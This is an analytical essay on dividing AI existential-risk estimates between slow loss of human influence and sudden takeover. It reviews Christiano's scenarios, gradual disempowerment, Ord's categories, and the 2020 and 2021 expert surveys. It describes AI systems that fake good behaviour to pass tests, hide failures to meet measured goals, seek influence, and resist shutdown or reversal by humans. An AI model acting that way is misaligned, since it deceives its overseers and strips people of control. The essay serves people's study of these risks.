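# How forecasters divide AI existential risk between slow loss of human influence and sudden takeover

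## Two routes to catastrophe and three ways to count it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other loss from which humanity can never recover. Many researchers and forecasters have estimated its probability, informally called p(doom). These estimates are hard to compare because people define "doom" differently. Of two people who answer 20%, one may be thinking of a machine that kills everybody within days, and the other of a comfortable population, a century from now, that no longer decides anything important.

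These two people disagree about the route. In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power in a short, identifiable episode. In slow erosion, humans lose influence over the future step by step, without any single seizure of power. They also disagree about the end state, or what is left afterwards: no humans at all, a collapsed civilization, or humans alive without control of their future. In the scenarios researchers have written down, how suddenly the catastrophe happens does not determine whether people survive it.

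### A slow failure and a sudden one

Paul Christiano (2019), a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, described both routes in the essay *What failure looks like*. He thinks failure will probably differ from the stock picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, though he expects something closer to it if AI progresses faster.

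Christiano's slow story rests on the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Reported crime, for example, is much easier to count than actual crime. Machine learning allows a police force to try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones lower the count. For a while, actual crime falls too. Eventually the most effective strategies are to suppress complaints, hide failures and create a false sense of security, and the optimization selects them. Christiano expects the same of companies that pursue measured profit and of legislation designed to look helpful to constituents.

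People notice and patch the measures for a time. Eventually the patching becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so automated systems take it over, and those systems also pursue something measurable. There may be no date on which everyone agrees that things went wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Citizens get richer for a while, which makes it hard to tell whether anything is wrong. In the end, human values are one force among many, and not an especially strong one, though the scenario doesn't require mass death.

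Christiano argued in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could not simply reverse course once they had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

In Christiano's account, the sudden takeover begins during the slow loss of human influence. Training repeatedly adjusts an AI system in whatever direction raises its score. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because good performance is how it gains influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. They would be hard to weed out, because any test for good behaviour rewards the appearance of good behaviour, and the checks fail once the systems can outthink the people or programs checking them. Early on, they make themselves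 useful. Once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, an influence-seeking system gains more by positioning itself for the aftermath of such a failure than by cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first failures, which trigger others too fast for anybody to correct, and the influence-seeking systems remain after the breakdown.

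Christiano calls the slow ending a "whimper" and the sudden one a "bang", but he treats the bang as a rapid transition out of the whimper scenario. This makes it hard to divide a probability by pace. A forecaster who expects thirty years of eroding control and then a takeover within a week could classify that future as slow or sudden, depending on whether they measure from the start of the erosion or the start of the takeover.

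### Why institutions might stop serving people

The best-known account of the slow erosion of human influence is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which begins with the question of why economies and states serve human interests as well as they do.

Part of their answer is that people exert explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The larger part, they argue, is that institutions need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages and so give other firms a reason to make what workers want. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a motive to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse orders.

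AI removes the need for human participation. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't. As AI replaces labour, wages shrink as a share of income, and the economy responds less to what ordinary households want. The state comes to rely on AI profits for revenue, so it has less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. Automated police and armies do not refuse orders, and good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it starts. All of this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks and none plots against anyone.

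Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can make up for the failures of another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, it would replace lost wages, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues separate a milder outcome from a harsher one. In *relative* disempowerment, people keep their wealth, perhaps through share ownership or a basic income, but gradually lose almost all influence over economic and political decisions. In *absolute* disempowerment, they cannot meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process could plausibly end in human extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*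 (2025) has a flowchart of much the same path, from widespread AI use through the loss of jobs to people who cannot afford what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an earlier scenario, from 2024, that the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls extinction by industrial dehumanization. Industries automate until together they can sustain an economy with no humans in it, and then pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict kills the people who remain.

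The closest thing to a real-world test of the theory is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxes. These governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens, as the theory predicts. But they still rely on human soldiers and officials, and they commonly share some of the wealth to keep important groups loyal. The precedent supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment, which is the kind that matters for extinction.

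Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one contain only feedback that makes the risk worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organized against them and redirected them, and he finds it implausible that societies would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. His objection is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protest and revolution, and Christiano expects populist movements for reform. They argue that these responses would be too weak or badly aimed. But neither work measures how strong resistance would be, and any probability of slow erosion depends heavily on that.

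Jedlička's objection also makes it harder to separate slow catastrophes from sudden ones. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could by itself set off a major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, some gradual losses of human influence would reverse, and others would become abrupt for reasons that have little to do with an AI system taking power.

### Risk that strikes and risk that builds up

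In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

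Her example of decisive risk is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. Somebody gives a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so the AI takes control of computers, factories and energy supplies, and each gain makes the next one easier. It eliminates humans not out of malice but because they might interfere or because it can use their atoms.

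Her accumulative story takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated media have wrecked public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already fragile markets, and riots follow. Distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, an outcome no single AI application could have caused.

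Kasirzadeh's two types of risk differ mostly in cause, so they don't correspond exactly to sudden and slow. In one, a single superintelligence has effects that reach everywhere. In the other, which she calls accumulative, the separate harms of many AI systems compound until a final trigger causes a sudden collapse. Gradual disempowerment fits neither definition perfectly, because it has many causes but needs no final trigger or visible collapse.

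Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. That is a fair reason to think a collapse could become global, but not much of a reason to think it would be permanent, which it must be to count as existential.

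### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. As the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page words his definition, a risk is existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A catastrophe can meet the second condition without killing anyone. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Bostrom also described a "whimper", in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values over a relatively long time.

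In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes by the kind of future in which humanity becomes stuck: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilization survives but is permanently in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the two that people survive. For collapse, he imagined a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and for dystopia, a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime gains global power and never loses it.

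An EA Forum entry on dystopia notes that Ord's book further divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them: none, some, or most or all. The last category is important for slow erosion because citizens in relative disempowerment might be rich, well entertained and quite satisfied. On Ord's view, that could still be an existential catastrophe if the loss of potential is great enough and permanent, though others might not consider it one.

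These definitions allow three ways of counting. The *potential-based count* includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. The *collapse-based count* includes extinction, plus any fall in population or output from which civilization never recovers. Forecasting surveys substitute numerical thresholds for this condition because nobody can observe that a recovery never happens. The *extinction-only count* includes only outcomes in which no humans remain. Each count is a subset of the one before it, so a forecaster's probability for a given period cannot rise as the definition narrows.

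Bostrom's wording refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which might include AI systems that outlived humanity. If those systems went on to build something of great value, human extinction would arguably not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Ord and Kasirzadeh avoid this problem by referring to humanity instead, and the nesting of the three counts depends on their usage.

Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, using a potential-based count. A reviewer of his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarked that permanent dystopia seems to make up a larger share of the risk for AI than for other dangers. If so, counting only extinction would reduce the AI figure by a larger fraction than, say, the asteroid figure. The reviewer gave no number, so the remark can't be used to estimate the size of the reduction.

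### Pace against end state

Setting the two routes against the three end states gives six combinations, and the scenarios already described fill all of them.

| | Humans extinct | Civilization collapsed | Humans alive without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | The paperclip maximizer, as Kasirzadeh retells it | Christiano's cascade of automation failures | Christiano's "bloodless revolutions" |
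| **Slow** | Critch's industrial dehumanization, cited by Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario | Christiano's world run on easily measured goals |

A short passage near the end of Christiano's essay describes a bloodless revolution. Armies and government departments have become so automated that leaders hold authority in name only. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The leaders panic and try to respond, but they have to act through the same automated systems. Humans have lost control, possibly without any overt catastrophe.

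Two placements in the table are judgement calls. Christiano expects "lots of obvious destruction" from the cascade but does not say how many people survive or whether they ever rebuild, so the cascade could belong one column to the left or right. Kasirzadeh's scenario is in the slow row because it builds up over a long time, although it ends violently.

The table still shows that the speed of a route doesn't determine whether people survive it, which is the most important point for reading published estimates. Critch's route takes years and kills everyone, while the bloodless revolution could be over in a day with every human still alive. A survey in which people divide their risk between slow and sudden routes therefore doesn't measure how much of that risk is a risk of extinction. Measuring that requires a second question about what happens to people on each route.

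### Conditional probabilities, medians and means

That second question calls for a *conditional probability*, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another thing happens. Picture 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of them AI causes an existential catastrophe on the potential-based count, suddenly in 12 and slowly in 8. If humans die out in 9 of the 12 sudden cases, the probability of extinction given a sudden catastrophe is 9/12, or 75%. If they die out in 2 of the 8 slow cases, the probability of extinction given a slow catastrophe is 25%. In general:

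P(extinct) = P(sudden) × P(extinct given sudden) + P(slow) × P(extinct given slow)

Here that comes to 9% + 2% = 11%. Dividing the narrow probability by the broad one gives the *remaining share*, the fraction of the original estimate that still counts under the narrower definition. For this forecaster it is 11/20, or 55%.

A second forecaster may agree with the first on the total of 20, split into 12 sudden futures and 8 slow ones, yet think that AI systems in control would usually leave people alive. Suppose this forecaster expects extinction in 3 of the sudden futures and none of the slow ones. The extinction-only figure is then 3%, which is 15% of the broad count. Estimating extinction risk by subtracting the slow futures from the broad count would give 12% for both forecasters, which is close to the first forecaster's figure only by luck and is four times the second's.

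Published estimates often include another kind of condition, such as "given that someone builds AI more capable than humans by 2070". If the risk under that condition is 20% and the condition has a 50% chance of being met, this scenario adds 10 percentage points to the overall risk. Quoting the 20% without the condition makes the risk look twice as large.

Surveys add one more complication, because they have to boil many answers down to a single figure. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The *median* is the middle answer when all of them stand in order. A few very high answers pull the mean up and barely move the median, and answers about AI risk can range from close to zero to close to certainty. Three invented forecasters are enough to show the effect:

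| | Extinction | Other existential catastrophe | Total | Remaining share, extinction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 2% | 3% | 33% |
| Second forecaster | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Third forecaster | 47% | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Median | 1% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Mean | 16% | 4% | 20% | 44% |

The mean total is twice the median total, entirely because of the third forecaster. The means of the two parts add up to the mean total (16 + 4 = 20), but the medians do not add up to the median total (1 + 2 is not 10). Dividing these figures is even less reliable. The median for extinction divided by the median total gives a remaining share of 10%, while the same division with means gives 80%. None of the three forecasters holds either view, so a remaining share calculated from a survey's summary figures may not match the view of anyone who took part. The reliable method is to divide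 one person's extinction estimate by that person's total for the same period.

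## The 2020 survey that asked researchers which AI catastrophe they expected

People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is may still agree about what form it would take. To separate the two questions, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in August 2020 to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios had occurred (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, which don't depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

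The survey went to 135 researchers, most of them at organizations that work on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. All of them already took the danger seriously enough to work on it, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

Clarke and colleagues used a definition of "existential catastrophe" from Bostrom that counts a drastic, permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. One of them later conceded that some respondents may have taken the term to mean only extinction, because people often skip the definitions in a survey.

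### The six options

Respondents assigned probabilities to five named scenarios and a catch-all. The "Superintelligence" scenario takes its name from Bostrom's 2014 book, and two of the others come from Christiano's 2019 essay.

| Option | What happens | Route | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Sudden | Very little that people value, with or without humans |
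| Part 2 of *What failure looks like* | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Sudden, after a slow build-up | No humans, or humans with no influence at all |
| Part 1 of *What failure looks like* | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | Slow | Humans with less influence |
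| War | Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Neither | Any of the three end states |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, outside a war of that kind | Neither | Any of the three end states |
| Other | Anything else | Unknown | Unknown |

War and misuse belong to neither route because people, not AI systems, do the damage. Misuse is an especially broad category. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the survey, gives examples ranging from terrorists with a bioweapon to a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever.

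Part 1 is the only option that plainly describes slow erosion, and Clarke and colleagues defined it narrowly. Respondents had to exclude any future in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurred. Since Christiano's sudden breakdown grows out of the slow loss of control, a long erosion that ended in a takeover would count as Part 2. The probability for Part 1 therefore covers only erosion that never turns into a takeover. The probability that erosion plays an important part in the catastrophe must be higher.

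The description of Part 1 is also rather mild. In it, humans permanently lose "some influence", which could describe many ordinary events in history. Respondents had to assume an existential catastrophe, so they presumably pictured a severe loss, but each had to decide how severe.

It isn't clear that people survive Part 1. A September 2021 comparison of seven takeover scenarios, which drew on the survey's results, contains a guess of perhaps 50:50 that the AI systems would leave some humans alone. The reasoning is that survival depends on how much of the world the systems' measures cover. Systems that must keep crime figures, reported life satisfaction and many other measures looking good would find it hard to kill everybody without the deaths showing up in those measures. Systems with a cruder goal, such as maximum industrial output, wouldn't have that obstacle, and might use up drinking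 water or oxygen because machines don't need them. The 50:50 figure has no calculation behind it, but it is a reason not to assume that everybody lives in the survey's slow option.

### What the researchers answered

The researchers gave similar probabilities to all the named scenarios. The median for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". A preprint of the full paper gives means of 16% for "Superintelligence", 16% for Part 2 and 18% for Part 1. On average, they thought slow erosion was about as likely as either form of sudden takeover, and a little over half as likely as the two combined.

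The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals that people did not intend, take control of the future. This figure is the median of the totals from adding each person's three answers. It is a better measure of how much of the risk these researchers attributed to AI takeover than the sum of the three separate medians, which is at most 37.5%.

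Respondents disagreed widely, even though the scenarios' average probabilities were similar. Nearly all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, an interquartile range of 15 percentage points. The widest interquartile range for any option was 31 points.

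Clarke and colleagues compare the respondents' disagreement with a hypothetical case in which they split evenly into six camps, each completely certain of its own option. The average answer would then have been about 28 points from the mean. The actual distance was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the option. Respondents were far from completely polarized, but the averages don't reflect a consensus.

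Professional background explains only a little of the disagreement. People who worked on policy leaned towards war and misuse, while people with technical jobs leaned towards misaligned AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the difference was roughly 10% against 15%. Clarke and colleagues also found only weak correlations between scenarios, so a researcher's worry about one did little to predict their worry about the others.

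Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median certainty rating was 2, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). When a reader tried to use the shares to rank fields of research by importance, one of the survey's authors advised against it, partly because respondents were so unsure.

Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They may have done this without finding the scenario any less plausible in itself. Most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and because the shares have to add up to 100%, any probability given to a new alternative has to come from older ones. Still, the field had clearly moved away from treating a single, sudden takeover as the standard story.

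### Averages that add up to more than 100%

The published means for the six options add up to at least 105%, with 16%, 16% and 18% for the takeover scenarios, at least 15% each for war and misuse, and 25% for "other". If every respondent had divided exactly 100% among the same six options, the means would add up to 100%. Rounding can't explain the excess, because subtracting half a point from every figure still leaves at least 102%.

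Skipped answers are a plausible reason the means don't add up to 100%. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents not to rate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. For example, one researcher might give 60% to war and 40% to everything else, while a colleague who has never thought about war leaves it blank and gives 100% to everything else. War would then have a mean of 60%, since only one person rated it, and everything else would have a mean of 70%. The means would add up to 130%, although each person's answers add up to 100%.

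If people who skip a scenario still spread a full 100% over the others, skipping can only push the total up, and the total here is too high. Skipping may also bias the individual means, because someone who has spent hours thinking about a scenario probably takes it more seriously than someone who hasn't thought about it.

Overlap between the scenarios could have the same effect. Several respondents pointed out that more than one scenario could happen in the same future. The wording allows a hostile superintelligence to appear in a world that also has many influence-seeking systems, for instance, and a respondent might count that future under both headings. While the questions were being tested, one tester would ask for a change to whether the scenarios excluded each other, and the next would ask for it to be changed back. The published summary doesn't give the number of people who rated each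 scenario, so readers can't tell from it how much of the excess comes from skipping and how much from overlap.

The September 2021 comparison assigns 49% to the three takeover scenarios, 26% to war and misuse combined, and 25% to "other", for a total of 100%. But the 26% is hard to reconcile with the published means, which are at least 15% each for war and misuse. It may have been calculated by subtracting 49 and 25 from 100. Scaling the published means down to total 100% would put war and misuse together closer to 30%.

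The 49% figure is more reliable because it comes from combining the three answers before averaging, and it is close to the median total of 50%. It may be slightly too low as a figure for AI takeover, because at least a few respondents used "other" for variations on the three takeover scenarios. The data are only precise enough to support an estimate of about half.

### Catastrophes from too little AI

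Clarke and colleagues counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter on the published results objected that this would seem to include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world that never built advanced AI, if a well-behaved AI would have prevented the war. A co-author replied that the team had meant to include such cases and should have made that clear.

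Another reader objected that this lumps together using too much AI and using too little, which need very different remedies. The same author defended the combination, arguing that humanity could avoid both kinds of catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. The survey's designers wanted to find out what researchers thought would go wrong, and they chose not to ask what anyone should do about it.

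That is a fair defence of the survey for its intended purpose, but the criticism matters more to anyone using the results to divide AI risk between slow and sudden routes. A nuclear war that AI failed to prevent is neither slow erosion nor sudden takeover. Respondents who included such wars had to give a smaller share to everything else, so their answers are not directly comparable with those of respondents who left them out. One of the survey's authors guessed that the issue had not occurred to most participants and probably made no meaningful difference, but one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include those catastrophes.

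### How likely the catastrophe was in the first place

Turning these shares into ordinary probabilities requires an estimate of the overall risk. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents for one, but the published summary doesn't include it. Astral Codex Ten reported from the full paper that, with no time limit, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-related existential catastrophe was about 10% and the mean was 23%. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was about 5%.

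A person who held the average view on both questions would give Part 1 a probability of 23% × 18%, or about 4%, and the two sudden takeover scenarios 23% × 32%, or about 7%. These figures are rough because multiplying two averages ignores that respondents who expected a catastrophe may have divided the probability among the scenarios differently from those who didn't.

Scott Alexander's blog post defines the risk too narrowly when it concludes that people in the field mostly assign about 10% to human extinction from unaligned AI. The 10% also covered war, misuse and futures in which humans survive with their potential destroyed. Respondents' probabilities of extinction from unaligned AI could not consistently exceed their answers to this broader question, and most were presumably a good deal lower.

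A second survey, from May 2021, produced much higher estimates. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. He first asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

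These figures are difficult to reconcile with the earlier ones. Bensinger's median for the risk from AI systems that defy their deployers' intentions was three times the 2020 median for the risk from all sources of AI catastrophe. The first risk should be smaller, because such systems are only one of those sources.

Some of the gap comes from who answered. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organization whose staff gave a mean answer of 80% to his second question. They made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the median was still 26% after excluding MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer. Bensinger suspected that the answer format contributed. He let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below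 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer seem normal.

The wording probably affected the answers too, because a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even if the two phrases are supposed to mean the same thing. One respondent, who answered 20% to both of Bensinger's questions, complained that "drastically less" could describe either a destroyed world or a wonderful future that might have been better still. Another imagined a happiness drug that leaves humanity content to live like monks. A third, who answered 98% and 96%, wrote about instant death and machines producing paperclips.

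In the discussion after the survey, Bensinger said that he would count the loss of 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Ord uses the term only for cases where very little of that potential remains. The survey did not set a threshold, so respondents could use either standard or something in between. The results support the view that many safety researchers considered the risk high, but they don't show how many of them expected people to die.

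### Later surveys

The 2020 shares are now six years old, and the survey's list of options predates *Gradual Disempowerment* by more than four years. Respondents who already expected human influence to erode slowly, with no misaligned AI involved, had no obvious option except "other", so Part 1 may understate how much slow erosion these researchers expected.

AI Impacts' list *AI Risk Surveys*, last updated in May 2023, includes only two surveys of AI safety and governance researchers, one by Bensinger and one by Clarke and colleagues. Their main questions differ, and Bensinger described his survey as a one-off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is closer to a successor. It includes a survey designed to measure how convincing AI experts find various accounts of how AI could cause a disaster. But an expert can find two accounts equally convincing and still think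 one is much more likely, so these ratings can't be used to update the 2020 probabilities.

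## Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates of takeover, mass death and a ruined future

In April 2023, Paul Christiano published his estimates of both the chance of an AI takeover and the chance that it would kill people, in a post titled *My views on "doom"*. Having one person's answers to both questions shows whether someone who fears a takeover also expects it to kill people, which survey averages can't show. Christiano's 2019 essay had supplied two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey. He had left OpenAI two years before the post and was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded.

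Christiano wrote the post because people had misinterpreted some numbers he gave on the *Bankless* podcast. He had given a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported the lower estimate, while other headlines used the 50%. In March, before the post, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had already given 10–20% as Christiano's number, in a list that follows a remark about the risk of human extinction.

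### How the 46% adds up

Christiano first estimates a 22% probability of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. This total includes a 15% probability that systems built by humans take over, and a 7% probability that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover happens later.

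His second estimate is a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, which he defines as AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points. The other 9 come from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. Some of those deaths would be only indirectly connected to AI, because technology would change the world so quickly that something else would kill people soon afterwards. Christiano wouldn't describe such deaths as "from AI", though he doubts that most people would find the distinction comforting.

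The third and largest estimate is a 46% probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gets there by adding three parts:

22% (takeover) + 9% (most humans die for other reasons) + 15% (the future is ruined in some other way) = 46%

Adding the full 20% for mass death to the 22% for takeover would count 11 points twice, because those futures contain both. Separating them gives five possibilities that don't overlap:

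| What happens | Probability | AI takeover? | Most humans dead within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and at least half of humanity survives the ten years | 11% | Yes | No |
| War, terrorism or something similar kills most humans | 9% | No | Yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | No | No |
| None of these | 54% | No | No |

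Christiano's 46% estimate for a ruined future includes a 20% chance that most humans die. The other 26 percentage points are for outcomes where the future is ruined but at least half of humanity is still alive after ten years, so counting only mass death would remove more than half of his total.

The sum combines a takeover estimate that has no stated deadline with a total that covers ten years. A reader asked whether "further down the line" meant within the ten years. Christiano replied that he thought almost all of the takeover probability fell within that period, but his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. If he had expected many later takeovers, he would have had to exclude them from the 46%.

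The post also doesn't say how the 11 points of takeover deaths divide between the systems humans build and their successors. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* includes a flow chart by a reader, Michael Trazzi, with a warning that the specific flows are probably guesses. The chance that most humans die if human-built systems take over could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If most humans die in every takeover by successors, those takeovers account for 7 of the 11 points, which leaves 4 out of 15 for human-built systems, or 27%. If successors never kill most humans, the figure is 11 out of 15, or 73%.

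Takeover makes up 22 of the 46 percentage points, or 48%, close to the median share of 50% for AI takeover in the 2020 survey. The match is only weak confirmation, because Christiano's own essay had helped define the survey's options.

### The 15 points without takeover or mass death

The last 15 points of the sum cover other ways of ruining the future during a period of accelerated technological change. Christiano's examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. He doesn't describe any of these in detail or divide the 15 points among them.

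He might have in mind AI-generated persuasion that leaves whole societies unable to tell what is true, or a dictator with an automated police force that never refuses an order. Governments could also instruct AI systems to enforce some constitution forever, before anyone understood what people would lose under it.

These cases are only partly slow erosion. A society that gradually loses its grip on reality fits the description well, since nobody seizes power. The dictator fits less well because he seizes power, although a human benefits instead of an AI system. The unwise commitment could be a single quick decision. All of these cases have to happen within ten years of powerful AI, while many accounts of slow erosion cover several decades.

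The ten-year limit applies to when the damage becomes irreversible, and the worst effects could come much later. If people handed over their last real influence in the eighth year but their living standards didn't fall until the fortieth, Christiano's 46% would include that future, because humanity would have lost the ability to change course within the ten years. The 46% would not include a future in which people could still recover control in the twentieth year.

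The 22% for takeover also includes some slow erosion. Christiano defines a takeover by who ends up governing and doesn't require it to happen quickly. AI systems that gained control of one government department after another would meet his definition, as would systems that seized everything in a week. Takeover and the 15-point remainder total 37 points, and slow erosion could account for hardly any of this or most of it. The post is therefore much more useful for separating end states than for separating slow routes from sudden ones.

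One reader was struck that Christiano seemed to rate the risk of humanity "going crazy" about as highly as the risk of takeover, and suggested that work on it could be valuable because so few people were doing any. The comparison overstates that risk a little, since the 15 points also cover dystopias, bad commitments and anything else he didn't list. Another reader doubted that people could do much about the problem now, because it would arise later than takeover, when humanity would already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to draw on.

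### Who dies, and when

When a reader asked what he meant by dying, Christiano explained that "most humans" meant more than half of humanity, and that his probability of this was fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expected to be killed, averaged over all possible futures. A 20% chance of a disaster that kills everyone, with no deaths otherwise, gives an average of 20%, but if the disaster kills only 60% of people, the average is 12%. He therefore seems to picture most of these disasters as killing nearly everyone, though disasters that kill a large minority could also raise the average.

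Christiano was less careful about extinction. In the sum for the 46%, he called the 9 points an "additional extinction probability", though he had just defined them as the probability that most humans die for reasons other than takeover. He later admitted this was imprecise. He had assumed the probability of extinction was very similar to the probability of most humans dying, and he still thought this was "kind of close to true" but wasn't sure exactly what his view was.

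This also affects the 46% total. A war that killed 60% of humanity would count towards the 9 points, but the survivors might rebuild, and then humanity would not have irreversibly ruined its future. If Christiano gives such recoveries any real probability, the total is slightly too high by his own definition.

Another reader pointed out that the 11% for deaths through takeover covers only the first ten years after powerful AI, so it leaves out people who die later. Dividing it by the 22% for takeover therefore gives only the minimum chance, apart from rounding, that a takeover would kill most humans, which is 50%. The reader gave the example of an extra 3% chance that a takeover kills most humans after the ten years are up, which would raise the conditional probability to (11 + 3)/22, or 64%. Christiano never gave a number for these later deaths.

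The same correction applies to the 15-point remainder, because a permanent dystopia might leave nearly everyone alive for ten years and still end in extinction a century later. The 26 points without mass death cover only the period up to the deadline, and some unknown part of them might involve mass death eventually.

The deadline also depends on when powerful AI arrives, so the figures are hard to compare with forecasts for a fixed year. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, the deaths would fall within Christiano's ten years but would not count in a forecast of extinction by 2050.

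### How seriously to take the numbers

Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". Taken literally, that is only enough precision to choose between values like 10%, 30% and 100%. He said he might answer the same question with 50%, 66% or 33% on different days, usually without having learned anything new. The second digits in his estimates are useful for checking that the parts add up, but they don't mean he can tell 46% from 40%.

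Only the 15% estimate for takeover by systems that humans build has much to do with Christiano's work. He advised against deferring even to that estimate, and more strongly against deferring to the rest, where he described himself as "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing". About two thirds of the 46% therefore comes from outside his area of expertise, including all 15 points for insanity, dystopia and unwise commitments.

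Christiano hadn't thought deeply about how many people would survive a takeover either. He considered survival possible mainly because AI systems might care a small amount about humans. He cared whether the chance that everyone dies was 10%, 50% or 90%, but the answer made little difference to his priorities, because he expected a world run by AI systems that don't care much about people to be pretty bad for them anyway. Readers who use his estimates to judge extinction risk are therefore relying on one of the least developed parts of his view.

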